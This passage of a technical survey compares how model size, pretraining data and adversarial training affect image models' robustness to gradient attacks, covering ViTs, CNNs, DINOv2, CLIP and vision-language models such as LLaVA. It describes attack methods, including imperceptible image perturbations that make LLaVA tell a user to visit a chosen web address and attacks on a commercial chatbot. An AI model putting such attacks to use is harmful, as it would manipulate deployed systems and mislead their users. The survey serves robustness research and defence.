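If each of 19 changes, the number of corruptions in this version of ImageNet-C, fools a model on 10% of images, the average success rate is 10%. An attacker who can choose the change for each image succeeds on 10% of images if all 19 changes fool the model on the same ones, on 86.5% (1 − 0.9¹⁹) if the failures are independent, and on every image if the failures overlap as little as possible. Improving the average may not help much. If each rate were halved to 5%, the attacker would still succeed on 62.3% of images in the independent case.

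A gradient attacker has far more than 19 options. At 4/255, each of the 150,528 inputs can take up to nine values if changes are limited to whole grey levels, and the attacker uses the gradient to choose which combinations to try.

Even the fixed masks show how much an average can hide. The last column here gives attack success on ImageNet for the mask that the six people saw, at the highest opacity:

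| Model | Parameters | Training images | Average over six categories | Polygon mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 1.2 million | 47.5% | 99.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 14 million | 31.8% | 89.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 14 million | 20.7% | 43.2% |
| SwinV2-L | 198 million | 14 million | 16.8% | 47.2% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 986 million | 5 billion | 22.8% | 87.4% |
| PaliGemma | 2.9 billion | 22 billion | 32.0% | 91.4% |
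| DINOv2-G | 1.1 billion | 142 million | 10.3% | 18.3% |

The CLIP model has three times as many parameters as ViT-L/16 and was trained on more than 350 times as much data. Its average is nine points lower, yet the mask fools it almost as often. ConvNeXt-L, a CNN, does much better than either. An attacker could exploit this without knowing the exact model, since Zimmerli and colleagues found that models in the same family usually have the same worst mask. DINOv2-G does well here too. Its highest rate for any mask is 26.6%, under the most opaque circles, compared with 96.5% for PaliGemma.

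Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, let the attacker choose from a fixed list of shifts and rotations. The attack shifts an image by up to 16 pixels each way, rotates it by up to 30 degrees, and succeeds if any of 2,511 combinations fools the model. ViTs and ResNets both lost much of their accuracy. ViTs with 16-pixel patches mostly kept their rank relative to the ResNets, while ViTs with 32-pixel patches fell behind. The test finds the worst case among the listed combinations, but the attacker controls only three quantities (two shifts and an angle) instead of the image's 150,528 pixel values.

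Zimmerli and colleagues propose testing next whether their trends hold under gradient attacks. Other researchers have run such attacks on CLIP and DINOv2, and scaling laws for adversarially trained models are already based on them.

### Transformers and modern CNNs under distribution shift

Tests of this kind also supported some early claims about architecture. Paul and Chen (2022), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, asked whether ViTs might be inherently more robust and answered yes. They compared ViTs with BiT models, the ResNet-style CNNs that Mahmood and colleagues also used, on six fixed sets of test images. Both kinds of model were pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

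On ImageNet-C, ViT-L/16 had a corruption error of 45.5, compared with 58.3 for a somewhat larger BiT (lower is better, and AlexNet is set at 100). The ViTs did better on every type of corruption except changes in contrast. Results were less clear on ImageNet-9, which swaps the backgrounds of images. ViT-L/16 was more accurate than the BiT, but its accuracy fell by 6.8 points when the new background came from a different class instead of the same one, while the BiT's fell by 4.6.

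The paper's most striking result is on ImageNet-A, where ViT-L/16 had 28.1% accuracy, 4.3 times that of BiT-M-R101x3, which implies about 6.5% for the BiT model. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also measured 28.1% for ViT-L/16, but 25.0% for a ResNet with the same design, size and pretraining as the BiT model. Different preprocessing may explain the discrepancy. ImageNet-A is also a doubtful test of architecture because its makers selected photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, which may make the set harder for other ResNets.

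Paul and Chen credit the ViTs' results to attention as well as pretraining. Pinto, Torr and Dokania, in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object that such comparisons left out modern CNNs. They tested public models with ImageNet-21K pretraining on four shifted datasets, including ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, and ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings:

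| Model | Parameters | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R101x3 (CNN) | 387 million | 47.0% | 27.1% | 66.4% | 34.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 304 million | 61.5% | 47.1% | 74.3% | 46.0% |
| Swin-L | 195 million | 64.2% | 59.5% | 76.7% | 48.9% |
| ConvNeXt-L (CNN) | 196 million | 64.6% | 58.2% | 76.8% | 50.1% |
| ConvNeXt-XL (CNN) | 348 million | 66.0% | 61.1% | 77.2% | 52.7% |

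ViT-L/16 easily beats the older CNN, as Paul and Chen found, but both ConvNeXts beat ViT-L/16. Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L are almost the same size and score within 1.3 points of each other on every dataset. Pinto and colleagues also measured how well each model's confidence matched its accuracy and how reliably its errors could be detected, and they found no overall winner.

They also tested whether attention leads a model to learn better features. They fine-tuned each network on images that paired a handwritten digit with a car or a truck, where either half was enough to give the answer. Accuracy then stayed near 100% when they shuffled the vehicles at random, but fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, when they shuffled the digits. Like the CNNs, the transformers had learned the digits, which were the easier cue, and ignored the vehicles.

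Good results on shifted images don't carry over to gradient attacks. ConvNeXt and Swin lead in Pinto and colleagues' table, but in Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack tests at a budget of 0.001, ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S were among the weakest models and far less robust than ViT-S/16. Those two models were smaller than the ones in Pinto and colleagues' table and were trained differently.

### The same models under both kinds of test

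Bhojanapalli and colleagues provide the most direct check on how pretraining affects robustness, because they ran distribution-shift tests and gradient attacks on the same networks. They compared ViTs and BiT-style ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21K (12.8 million images by their count) or Google's JFT-300M (300 million images). For the gradient attack, they used PGD with a budget of one grey level on 1,000 images.

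| Model | Pretraining images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 1.3 million | 52.2% | 21.9% | 14.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 12.8 million | 65.8% | 38.0% | 10.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 300 million | 67.7% | 53.0% | 5.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.3 million | 49.3% | 17.9% | 13.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | 12.8 million | 70.0% | 40.6% | 16.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | 300 million | 76.1% | 65.3% | 19.7% |
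| ResNet-101x3 | 1.3 million | 53.4% | 24.5% | 7.3% |
| ResNet-101x3 | 12.8 million | 63.1% | 35.9% | 14.4% |
| ResNet-101x3 | 300 million | 69.2% | 62.6% | 19.5% |

As the pretraining dataset grew, ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet-R more than doubled, but its accuracy under PGD fell by almost two thirds. Accuracy under PGD also fell for ViT-B/32, which uses larger patches, from 17.2% to 9.5%. The paper's general claim that more pretraining data improves adversarial robustness is therefore false for both of its base-sized transformers. It holds for the four ResNets, which all scored higher after pretraining on JFT-300M than after training on ImageNet alone. The two large ViTs also improved, though ViT-L/32 peaked at 24.7% with the middle-sized dataset and then dropped to 17.6%.

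Larger ViTs were more robust to PGD only when they had enough training data. ViT-L/16 did slightly worse than ViT-B/16 when trained on ImageNet alone, but 14 points better with JFT-300M pretraining. Among the ResNets pretrained on JFT-300M, accuracy rose from 8.1% at 45 million parameters to 19.5% at 401 million, then fell to 17.9% at 965 million. More data also removed the ViTs' lead over the ResNets. With ImageNet alone, the ViTs scored 13.0% to 17.2% and the ResNets 2.0% to 10.5%. With JFT-300M, the two large ViTs were level with their ResNet counterparts and the two base ViTs were behind.

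All of these scores are probably too high. The attack took eight steps of an eighth of a grey level each, so it could reach the limit of the budget only by moving a pixel value in the same direction at every step. Benz and colleagues used 20 steps with the same budget on different images, and their ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-21K pretraining scored 2.5%, compared with 10.3% here. Relying on FGSM, a weaker attack, would again have made the larger models look more robust. The largest ResNet with JFT-300M pretraining scored 52.7% under FGSM and 17.9% under PGD.

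In this study, adapting the attack to the model greatly reduced one network's accuracy. ViT-B/16 with JFT-300M pretraining classified 85.6% of the 1,000 clean images correctly. Perturbations of one grey level computed with PGD on a ResNet lowered this to 85.2%, while perturbations of the same size computed on the ViT itself lowered it to 5.4%.

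## Large pretrained models under gradient-based attack

At the usual perturbation budgets, size and pretraining give a model with standard training almost no protection against an attacker who has its weights. The accuracy of the largest BiT models collapsed under PGD. The same happens to most of the encoders, such as CLIP and DINOv2, that turn images into feature vectors for the other components of current image systems. At budgets below one grey level, where models' scores still differ, larger models and datasets help in some comparisons and hurt in others.

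### Size and data below one grey level

Shao and colleagues ran AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001 on several sizes of four transformer families. Robust accuracy didn't rise steadily with size in any of them:

| Family | Tiny | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | – | 48.1% | 39.8% | 46.6% |
| DeiT | 23.4% | 30.2% | 20.4% | – |
| DeiT, distilled | 31.1% | 43.1% | 42.7% | – |
| Swin | 6.8% | 7.9% | 2.4% | 4.3% |

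The large ViT has 304 million parameters, six times as many as the small one, and scored 1.5 points lower. With 1,000 test images, that difference could be due to chance, but the base model's 8.3-point deficit is too large for sampling error to explain. In the other three families, clean accuracy rose with size, from 78.8% to 84.2% among the Swins, but robustness did not rise with it. At 0.003, the large ViT scored 8.5% and the small one 6.0%, so size may help slightly there.

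The two CNNs pretrained on extra images were less robust than the one trained on ImageNet alone. The ImageNet-only model, ResNet50-32x4d, kept 13.2% accuracy under attack. ResNet50-swsl, pretrained on 940 million images, kept 8.1%, and ResNeXt-32x4d-ssl, pretrained on 100 million, kept 6.5%. On clean images, both pretrained models were about three percentage points more accurate than ResNet50-32x4d.

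These comparisons are poorly controlled. The checkpoints came from different designers, and the base ViT was less accurate than the small one on clean images (75.7% against 77.6%), so it may just be poorly tuned. The two pretrained CNNs learned from their extra images by semi-supervised methods that weren't used to train ResNet50-32x4d, and these methods could have lowered robustness regardless of the amount of data. The results are therefore weak evidence that more data reduces robustness. Bhojanapalli and colleagues varied the pretraining set for a fixed architecture and also got mixed results.

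### DINOv2 from small to giant

DINOv2 gives a better test of size because its four versions share a training set. *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025) trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of each version and attacked it on ImageNet with 30 steps of PGD at 8/255. It kept every attacked image at a PSNR of at least 40 dB, which limits the typical change to about 2.6 grey levels, and rounded pixel values to whole levels.

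| DINOv2 version | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | about 22 million | 80.0% | 0.0% |
| Base | 86 million | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Large | about 300 million | 85.5% | 0.3% |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 85.2% | 0.3% |

Making DINOv2 50 times larger let it classify three more images in a thousand correctly under attack. Versions with register tokens, which are extra learned tokens that remove artefacts from the attention maps, did slightly better, with accuracy rising from 0.0% for the small model to 0.9% for the giant one. The giant DINOv2 also had the lowest average error in the tests by Zimmerli and colleagues, which used image changes fixed in advance.

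In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) found the same collapse at a smaller budget and on a different task, retrieving pictures of the same place from a collection. Their attack used 50 PGD steps and no labels to push the attacked image's features away from the original's. At 3/255, retrieval scores out of 100 fell from 84.5 for the small version, 88.2 for the base and 88.9 for the large to 0.46 for all three.

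They also tested the small version on images with ordinary distortions. On a classification task, its accuracy was 94.9% on clean images, 94.6% after JPEG compression, 90.8% after blurring, and 0.0% under PGD. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports the same contrast between distortion and attack.

Other self-supervised encoders are similarly fragile. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) tested transformers and ResNets trained with two such methods, DINO and MoCo, on ImageNet. Their clean accuracy was 73% to 78%, but every model's accuracy fell below 9% under two of the paper's PGD settings.

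*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports a result more favourable to DINOv2. White-box PGD succeeded at most 62% of the time against a DINOv2-based detector of AI-generated images, while other detectors did worse. The paper treats white-box PGD as an upper limit on attack success, but a better attack might exceed 62%.

### Why defended models can make size look useful

Size appears to help much more when the model has a defence that the attacker doesn't account for. Pulfer and colleagues appended ten tokens to DINOv2's input and trained only those tokens, on 1,600 images, to keep an attacked image's features close to those of the original image. Accuracy under PGD rose to 31.9% for the small version, 50.0% for the base, 62.9% for the large and 63.1% for the giant.

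The attacker computes the perturbation on the model without the new tokens, which the defender keeps secret. The paper calls this a white-box attack, but it is in effect a transfer attack from the undefended model to the defended one. An attacker who had the tokens could include them when computing gradients, and the 63.1% doesn't measure robustness to that attack.

Belousov and colleagues' defence reduces each colour channel to a few levels and spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels, a technique called dithering. They tested it against SIA, an attack that averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the image so that the perturbation survives processing. With three levels per channel, retrieval scores under SIA were 72.0, 82.8 and 88.9 for the small, base and large versions. The large version's score was almost as high as its score on clean images.

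Much of this pattern probably arises because larger models tolerate distortion better. Without any attack, dithering lowered the small version's accuracy by 7.3 points and the large version's by only 0.3. If dithering scrambles a perturbation computed without accounting for it, the model mainly has to handle coarse, speckled images.

The small version also faced an adaptive attack on the classification task, and its accuracy with dithering alone fell from 75.2% to 69.3%. Adding a blur after the dithering reduced the drop to about two points. However, the adaptive attack appears to have been weak. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attack treated it as if it passed values through unchanged. When the attack simulated the defender's three levels at every step, the defended model scored 89.9%, compared with 79.6% under the attack that ignored the defence. An adaptive attack doing worse than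 one that ignores the defence is a sign of gradient masking.

A smaller defended model can also be more robust than a larger one. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) built a defended system for spotting faulty products and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The system was scored on separating faulty from normal images, where guessing gives 50. Under attack, it scored 76.2 with the small DINOv2, 68.0 with the base and 69.8 with the large. The paper suggests that deeper networks amplify small input changes. Small DINOv2 features had already worked best for this kind of task on clean images, so the ranking may partly reflect the task.

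### CLIP and SigLIP inside vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures. Many pass the image through a CLIP encoder and give the features to a language model with billions of parameters. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked two such models, OpenFlamingo 9B and LLaVA-1.5 7B. Both use the original CLIP ViT-L/14, pretrained on 400 million image-text pairs.

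An attack built to break OpenFlamingo and LLaVA ran Auto-PGD for 100 steps against several reference captions or answers in turn, set aside the images on which the model had already failed, and attacked the rest again at higher numerical precision. For questions, it also steered the model towards chosen wrong answers. At 2/255, accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 48.5% to 1.8% for OpenFlamingo and from 74.5% to 2.9% for LLaVA. At 4/255, both scored 0.0%. The language model added no protection, since the attacker can compute gradients through it as well as through the encoder.

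Schlarmann and Hein showed in 2023 that an attacker can also choose a model's exact output by making imperceptible changes to an image. In one example from *Robust CLIP*, a street photograph altered by at most 4/255 made LLaVA tell the user to visit a web address.

Weaker attacks make a model look more robust than it is. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), LLaVA with the original CLIP scored 28.4% on VQAv2 under attack at 4/255 and 26.3% at 8/255, but it scored 0% under another, apparently stronger attack at 8/255.

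*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) found that PGD lowered LLaVA's accuracy by up to 36 points, while the drop for Llama 3.2 Vision levelled off at about 10 points as the attack budget grew. The paper tentatively attributes the gap to differences in architecture and training. But Athalye and colleagues list this kind of plateau among the warning signs of gradient masking. Until someone tests Llama 3.2 Vision with an attack tuned to it, its robustness advantage over LLaVA is doubtful.

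The same caution applies to SigLIP, the encoder in PaliGemma. Belousov and colleagues attacked it at 3/255 by pushing its features away from the originals, without using PaliGemma's answers:

| VQAv2 question type | Clean accuracy | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 95.9% | 82.4% | 71.0% |
| Number | 72.7% | 50.3% | 32.4% |
| Other | 77.1% | 51.8% | 32.7% |

PaliGemma kept far more accuracy than LLaVA did under *Robust CLIP*'s attack. However, an attack can move the features a long way without moving them in the direction that changes the answer. SIA did much more damage with the same budget, so PGD had missed harmful perturbations. An attack aimed at the answers might find more harmful ones than SIA did.

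Attacks that push an image's features towards a chosen target can be very effective. Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, altered retinal photographs so that a medical ViT's features matched those of an image with a different diagnosis. At a budget of 0.02, about five grey levels per pixel, the model's accuracy fell from 81.3% to between 5% and 6%.

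### Adversarially fine-tuned encoders

Retraining CLIP adversarially from the start would be extremely expensive. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the finished encoder for two epochs on ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per image. They put the cost at about 0.2% of CLIP's original training. Their method, FARE, minimises

max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the one in training, and z is a perturbed version of the image x. The attacker moves the features as far as possible from where the original encoder put the clean image, and training pulls them back. The method needs no labels. Because the features of clean images also stay close to their old values, the new encoder can replace the old one without any retraining of the language model.

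An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match perturbed ImageNet images with the text for their correct classes. This training can distort features that matter for other classes. It also constrains only the direction of the feature vector, while vision-language models use its length too.

The table gives results for LLaVA with each encoder. Caption scores measure agreement with human descriptions and can exceed 100.

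| Encoder | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 115.5 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% | 88.3 | 35.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% | 109.9 | 31.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% | 102.4 | 40.9 |

FARE training at 4/255 lowers clean accuracy on VQAv2 by 6.2 points, but the model keeps 30.5% accuracy under an attack that reduces the original model's accuracy to zero. TeCoA is about a point more accurate under attack but loses 11.3 points of clean accuracy. The encoders trained at 2/255 still did fairly well against 4/255 attacks that aimed only for a wrong answer, but Schlarmann and colleagues found full protection against targeted attacks only in the encoders trained at 4/255.

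These encoders have the same architecture and number of parameters as the original CLIP and started from its weights. Brief adversarial training therefore improved robustness at 4/255 far more than scaling DINOv2 to 50 times more parameters did at a similar visible distortion.

Adversarial fine-tuning can improve results on clean images for some tasks. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) fine-tuned CLIP and DINO encoders at 4/255 and used them to judge which of two images looks more like a third. On clean images, the CLIP encoders' agreement with human judgments rose by 3% to 7% with both fine-tuning methods.

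### The universal law of robustness

There is a theoretical reason to expect larger models to be more robust. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that a small model can't fit noisy training data closely and also change smoothly between examples. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the model's output can change per unit of ℓ2 distance in the input. For n training examples with d inputs each, and a model with p parameters that fits the examples more closely than the noise in their labels should allow,

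L ≥ roughly √(nd/p)

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the model fits. If p is about n, the bound on L is about √d, or 388 for an ImageNet picture. Only when p reaches n·d does the bound fall to about 1.

The proof starts with a single smooth function and random labels of +1 and −1. Isoperimetry, the main assumption about the data, implies that a smooth function of many inputs takes nearly the same value almost everywhere. Such a function is very unlikely to be near +1 on one random half of the images and near −1 on the other. The chance that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). With N different functions to choose from, the chance that any of them fits is at most

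N · exp(−nd/L²) = exp(log N − nd/L²)

This is tiny unless log N is at least about nd/L². For the functions that a model with p parameters of limited size can represent, log N is roughly proportional to p, so p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and 150,528 inputs, n·d is about 1.9 × 10¹¹, or 190 billion parameters. ViT-L has 307 million. But photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing d with an effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which natural images vary. The requirement depends enormously on this number:

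| Dimension assumed | Parameters needed for 1.28 million images | Compared with ViT-L |
|---|---|---|
| 40, a published estimate for ImageNet | 51 million | One sixth |
| 1,505, a hundredth of the input count | 1.9 billion | 6 times |
| 150,528, every input | 193 billion | 628 times |

ViT-L already meets the size requirement in the first row, but no network in these experiments comes close to the requirement in the last. Bubeck and Sellke's own estimate is 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, based on 14 million images and an assumed effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of inputs. They call the estimate speculative and warn that images packed into a small region would behave as if they had a higher dimension.

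*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the isoperimetry assumption and derives a bound for more general data that doesn't depend on d, with L at least roughly √(n/p). This bound requires only about as many parameters as training images, which is 1.28 million for ImageNet, and every ImageNet model discussed above has more than that.

The law also gives no reason to expect more data alone to make a model robust. The number of parameters it requires grows with the number of training examples, so fitting 142 million labelled images would take 111 times as many parameters as fitting 1.28 million equally closely. Large pretrained encoders may not need that many because they don't fit their training data so closely. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early, before the model fits the noise, could also avoid the need for a large model.

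Their theorem concerns regression and ℓ2 distance, while most of the attacks here are ℓ∞ attacks on classifiers. The Lipschitz constant is also an awkward measure for a classifier, because multiplying all its scores by ten multiplies L by ten without changing any decision. In *The Price of Robustness*, Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead use the average ℓ2 distance from an image to the nearest point where the decision changes. They again find that fitting the data with a large average distance takes about n·d parameters. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger distances. This is some evidence that size helps, but the average distance can grow and still be far too short to protect against attacks at 4/255.

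The law states only a necessary condition, which is that p must be large enough for some setting of the parameters to fit the data smoothly. A smooth fit may exist once p is large enough, and Bubeck and Sellke construct one with n(d + 1) parameters by placing a smooth bump at each training image. The theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find such a fit, since ordinary training minimises loss on the training images without penalising sharp changes between them.

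The fine-tuned CLIP encoders show that the ViT-L/14 architecture, with about 300 million parameters, can be substantially robust at 4/255, but CLIP's original training produced an encoder with no robustness at that budget. Singh and colleagues' adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B reached 56.1% at the same budget with under 90 million parameters. Lack of capacity therefore can't explain why larger models with standard training score zero.

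Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues, who also used adversarial training, on MNIST networks of different sizes. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, then reached about 95% at three million. The law predicts that one million to ten million parameters are needed, assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150. This rough agreement supports the view that adversarial training needs large networks, but it doesn't show that large networks become robust without adversarial training.

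### Commercial models and transfer

Companies usually keep the weights of their image-understanding models private, so attackers often rely on transfer. Pulfer and colleagues point out that transfer is easier when a company builds on a public encoder, because the attacker can download the same encoder.

*Backbone is All You Need* tested attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, with an attacker who knew the frozen encoder but not the full detector. Attacking the encoder's output features directly had limited success. Training a substitute linear layer on top of the encoder and attacking through it worked better. The paper's own attack, SIAA, came close to the success rate of PGD with full access to the detector.

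Private weights haven't fully protected commercial systems either. Schlarmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Dong and colleagues successfully attacked Bard, then Google's chatbot, using large perturbations. That result is weak evidence of how commercial models would fare against perturbations of 4/255, and newer models may behave differently.

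## What more compute buys with adversarial training or at inference

The giant DINOv2 kept only 0.3% accuracy under PGD on ImageNet, despite its 1.1 billion parameters. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that an adversarially trained model of about the same size, the best from the AdvXL project, has 83.9% clean accuracy and 71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The two attacks weren't identical, but that can't explain a gap of 70 points.

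With adversarial training, extra compute improves robustness, but slowly. The most detailed measurements come from CIFAR-10, where the best accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 44% to 71% in six years.

### A power law with a small exponent

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 models on CIFAR-10. All were WideResNets (ResNets with more channels per layer), with 36 million to 266 million parameters. The researchers varied the activation function, the length of training and the number of attack steps per image, from one to ten. Some runs added a million synthetic images to the 50,000 real ones. Some used Mądry and colleagues' loss, and others used a variant called TRADES:

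L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

The first term rewards a correct answer on the clean image. The second penalises any difference between the model's outputs for the clean and perturbed images, and β sets the balance between the two terms.

The runs' total compute spanned two orders of magnitude. Debenedetti and colleagues divided this range into 19 bins, took the most robust model in each, and fitted

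robust accuracy = C · (compute)^α

The exponent α was 0.01, so ten times more compute multiplies robust accuracy by only 10^0.01, or 1.023. The paper's best model had 60.14% robust accuracy, which by this law would rise to about 61.5% with ten times the compute and 63.0% with a hundred times. The exponent for carbon emissions was 0.95, so ten times the compute would multiply emissions by almost nine.

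Debenedetti and colleagues say that standard training benefits much more from extra compute than adversarial training does, citing earlier work rather than their own runs. Each step of adversarial training also takes more compute. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) count an ordinary training step as equivalent to three forward passes through the network. A TRADES training step with a ten-step attack takes 27, including 21 to create the perturbed image. This ninefold increase applies at every scale, so it raises the compute needed for robustness but doesn't explain why robustness improves so slowly as compute grows.

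A shortage of data is a better explanation. The extra compute went to larger networks, longer training and stronger attacks, while the number of different images never exceeded about a million. Debenedetti and colleagues found that when they added the synthetic images, compute helped more and model size mattered more.

Their law is also only a rough guide, because it can't represent a plateau and its exponent has only one significant digit. Implementation details also mattered a great deal. The team copied a published setup that had reached 63.58% but got 59.92%, for reasons they couldn't find. Taken at face value, the law implies that closing this 3.7-point gap would take almost 400 times more compute.

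### A law that includes data quality

Bartoldson and colleagues ran 238 training runs, using more than 10²² arithmetic operations in total. For their scaling laws, they trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven versions of image generators, ranging from poor to very good. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. The best generator had an FID of 1.65.

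Their main law predicts the loss L from the number of parameters N and training images D:

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. E is the loss that remains no matter how large both become. With perfect synthetic images, B is 9.89 and E is 0.48. At an FID of 1.65, the published formulas give a B of about 7.5 and an E of 0.56. Poorer images therefore raise the minimum loss and reduce the benefit of a larger dataset.

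The law implies that model and dataset should grow at about the same rate if the synthetic data is good. The previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the compute used to train it. A model with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same compute, reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, about a point higher. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a network with 366 million parameters on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different synthetic images and some real ones. It set a new record of 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy.

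Their fit also gives an estimate of what further scaling would bring. A second formula turns the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

For the record model's size and dataset, with an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. They add up to 0.695, which converts to a predicted accuracy of 73.6%. Accuracy under AutoAttack is usually about a point lower, so the real model did slightly better than the law predicts. Multiplying both N and D by ten takes a hundred times the compute and gives the second row below.

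| Compute, relative to the record run | Best generator (FID 1.65) | Perfect synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| 100 | 77.8% | 82.9% |
| 10,000 | 80.3% | 85.7% |
| Unlimited | 83.7% | 89.8% |

A hundredfold increase in compute adds about four points, and a perfect generator would add about as much without extra training compute. Debenedetti and colleagues' exponent also gives a gain of three to four points for a hundredfold increase, so the two studies roughly agree on how slowly robustness grows.

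The two studies disagree about how much robust accuracy a given amount of compute yields. The record model used roughly 34 times as much compute as Debenedetti and colleagues' largest setup, according to Bartoldson and colleagues' formula for training cost and assuming 50,000 images per epoch. The earlier power law would have predicted a rise in robust accuracy from about 60% to about 62%, but the record model scored more than 11 points above that prediction. Much of the difference probably comes from having 300 million good synthetic images instead of one million. A scaling law fitted to one training recipe can greatly underestimate what a better recipe will achieve.

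The same caution applies to the predicted plateau near 90%, which assumes perfect synthetic images and extends the curve far beyond any model the team trained. Another version of their law fits the data about as well and has a minimum loss of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into a plateau of 86.8%.

### Images that also fool people

Part of the plateau may come from the attack, because changes of 8/255 to a 32×32 image can alter what a person sees. Three members of Bartoldson's team looked at the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had made the record model misclassify. On average, they correctly identified about 64% of the attacked images, 25 percentage points less than for the clean versions.

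The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing a dog where the original showed a horse. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

If people recognised every image that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. That assumption favours people, and so does the comparison, because AutoAttack optimised the images to fool the network, not people. Three researchers are also a very small sample. The invalid images are good evidence that 100% isn't a sensible target at 8/255, but the two 90% figures may match so closely partly by luck.

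Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect data. That is some 700 million times the compute of the record run, and 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do it. By their published fit, accuracy would then be 88.7%, still slightly below the human estimate. They conclude that progress will need more efficient training methods and better architectures.

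### Larger runs on ImageNet and web data

AdvXL shows that ImageNet had more room for improvement. According to Zaremba and colleagues, it beat earlier work by more than ten points after training on about five billion examples. It had more than ten times as many parameters as Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B, which reached 56.1%, and saw about sixteen times as many examples. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling law predicts that increasing parameters and examples by the same factors would add only four or five points.

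AdvXL's result doesn't refute Bartoldson and colleagues' prediction, which was for CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255. AdvXL's result is for another dataset at half that budget, and its recipe may differ from Singh and colleagues' in ways besides scale. Bartoldson and colleagues say their findings need testing on other datasets and on ViTs.

Large-scale adversarial training has also improved vision-language models. Schlarmann and colleagues had only fine-tuned CLIP, to save compute. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) instead trains CLIP adversarially from scratch on web-scale data, perturbing each image so that the model matches it with the wrong caption. Δ²-LLaVA, a version of LLaVA built on this encoder, was also trained adversarially while it learned to follow instructions about images.

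Under attack at a perturbation budget of 4/255, Δ²-LLaVA answered 61.0% of VQAv2 questions correctly, twice the 30.5% that LLaVA reached with the FARE encoder trained at that budget. Web data can't account for the whole gain, because Δ²-LLaVA was also trained at a larger budget (8/255) and its defence covered more than the encoder. Its accuracy is still far above anything that pretraining without adversarial examples has achieved at 4/255.

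### Reasoning for longer before answering

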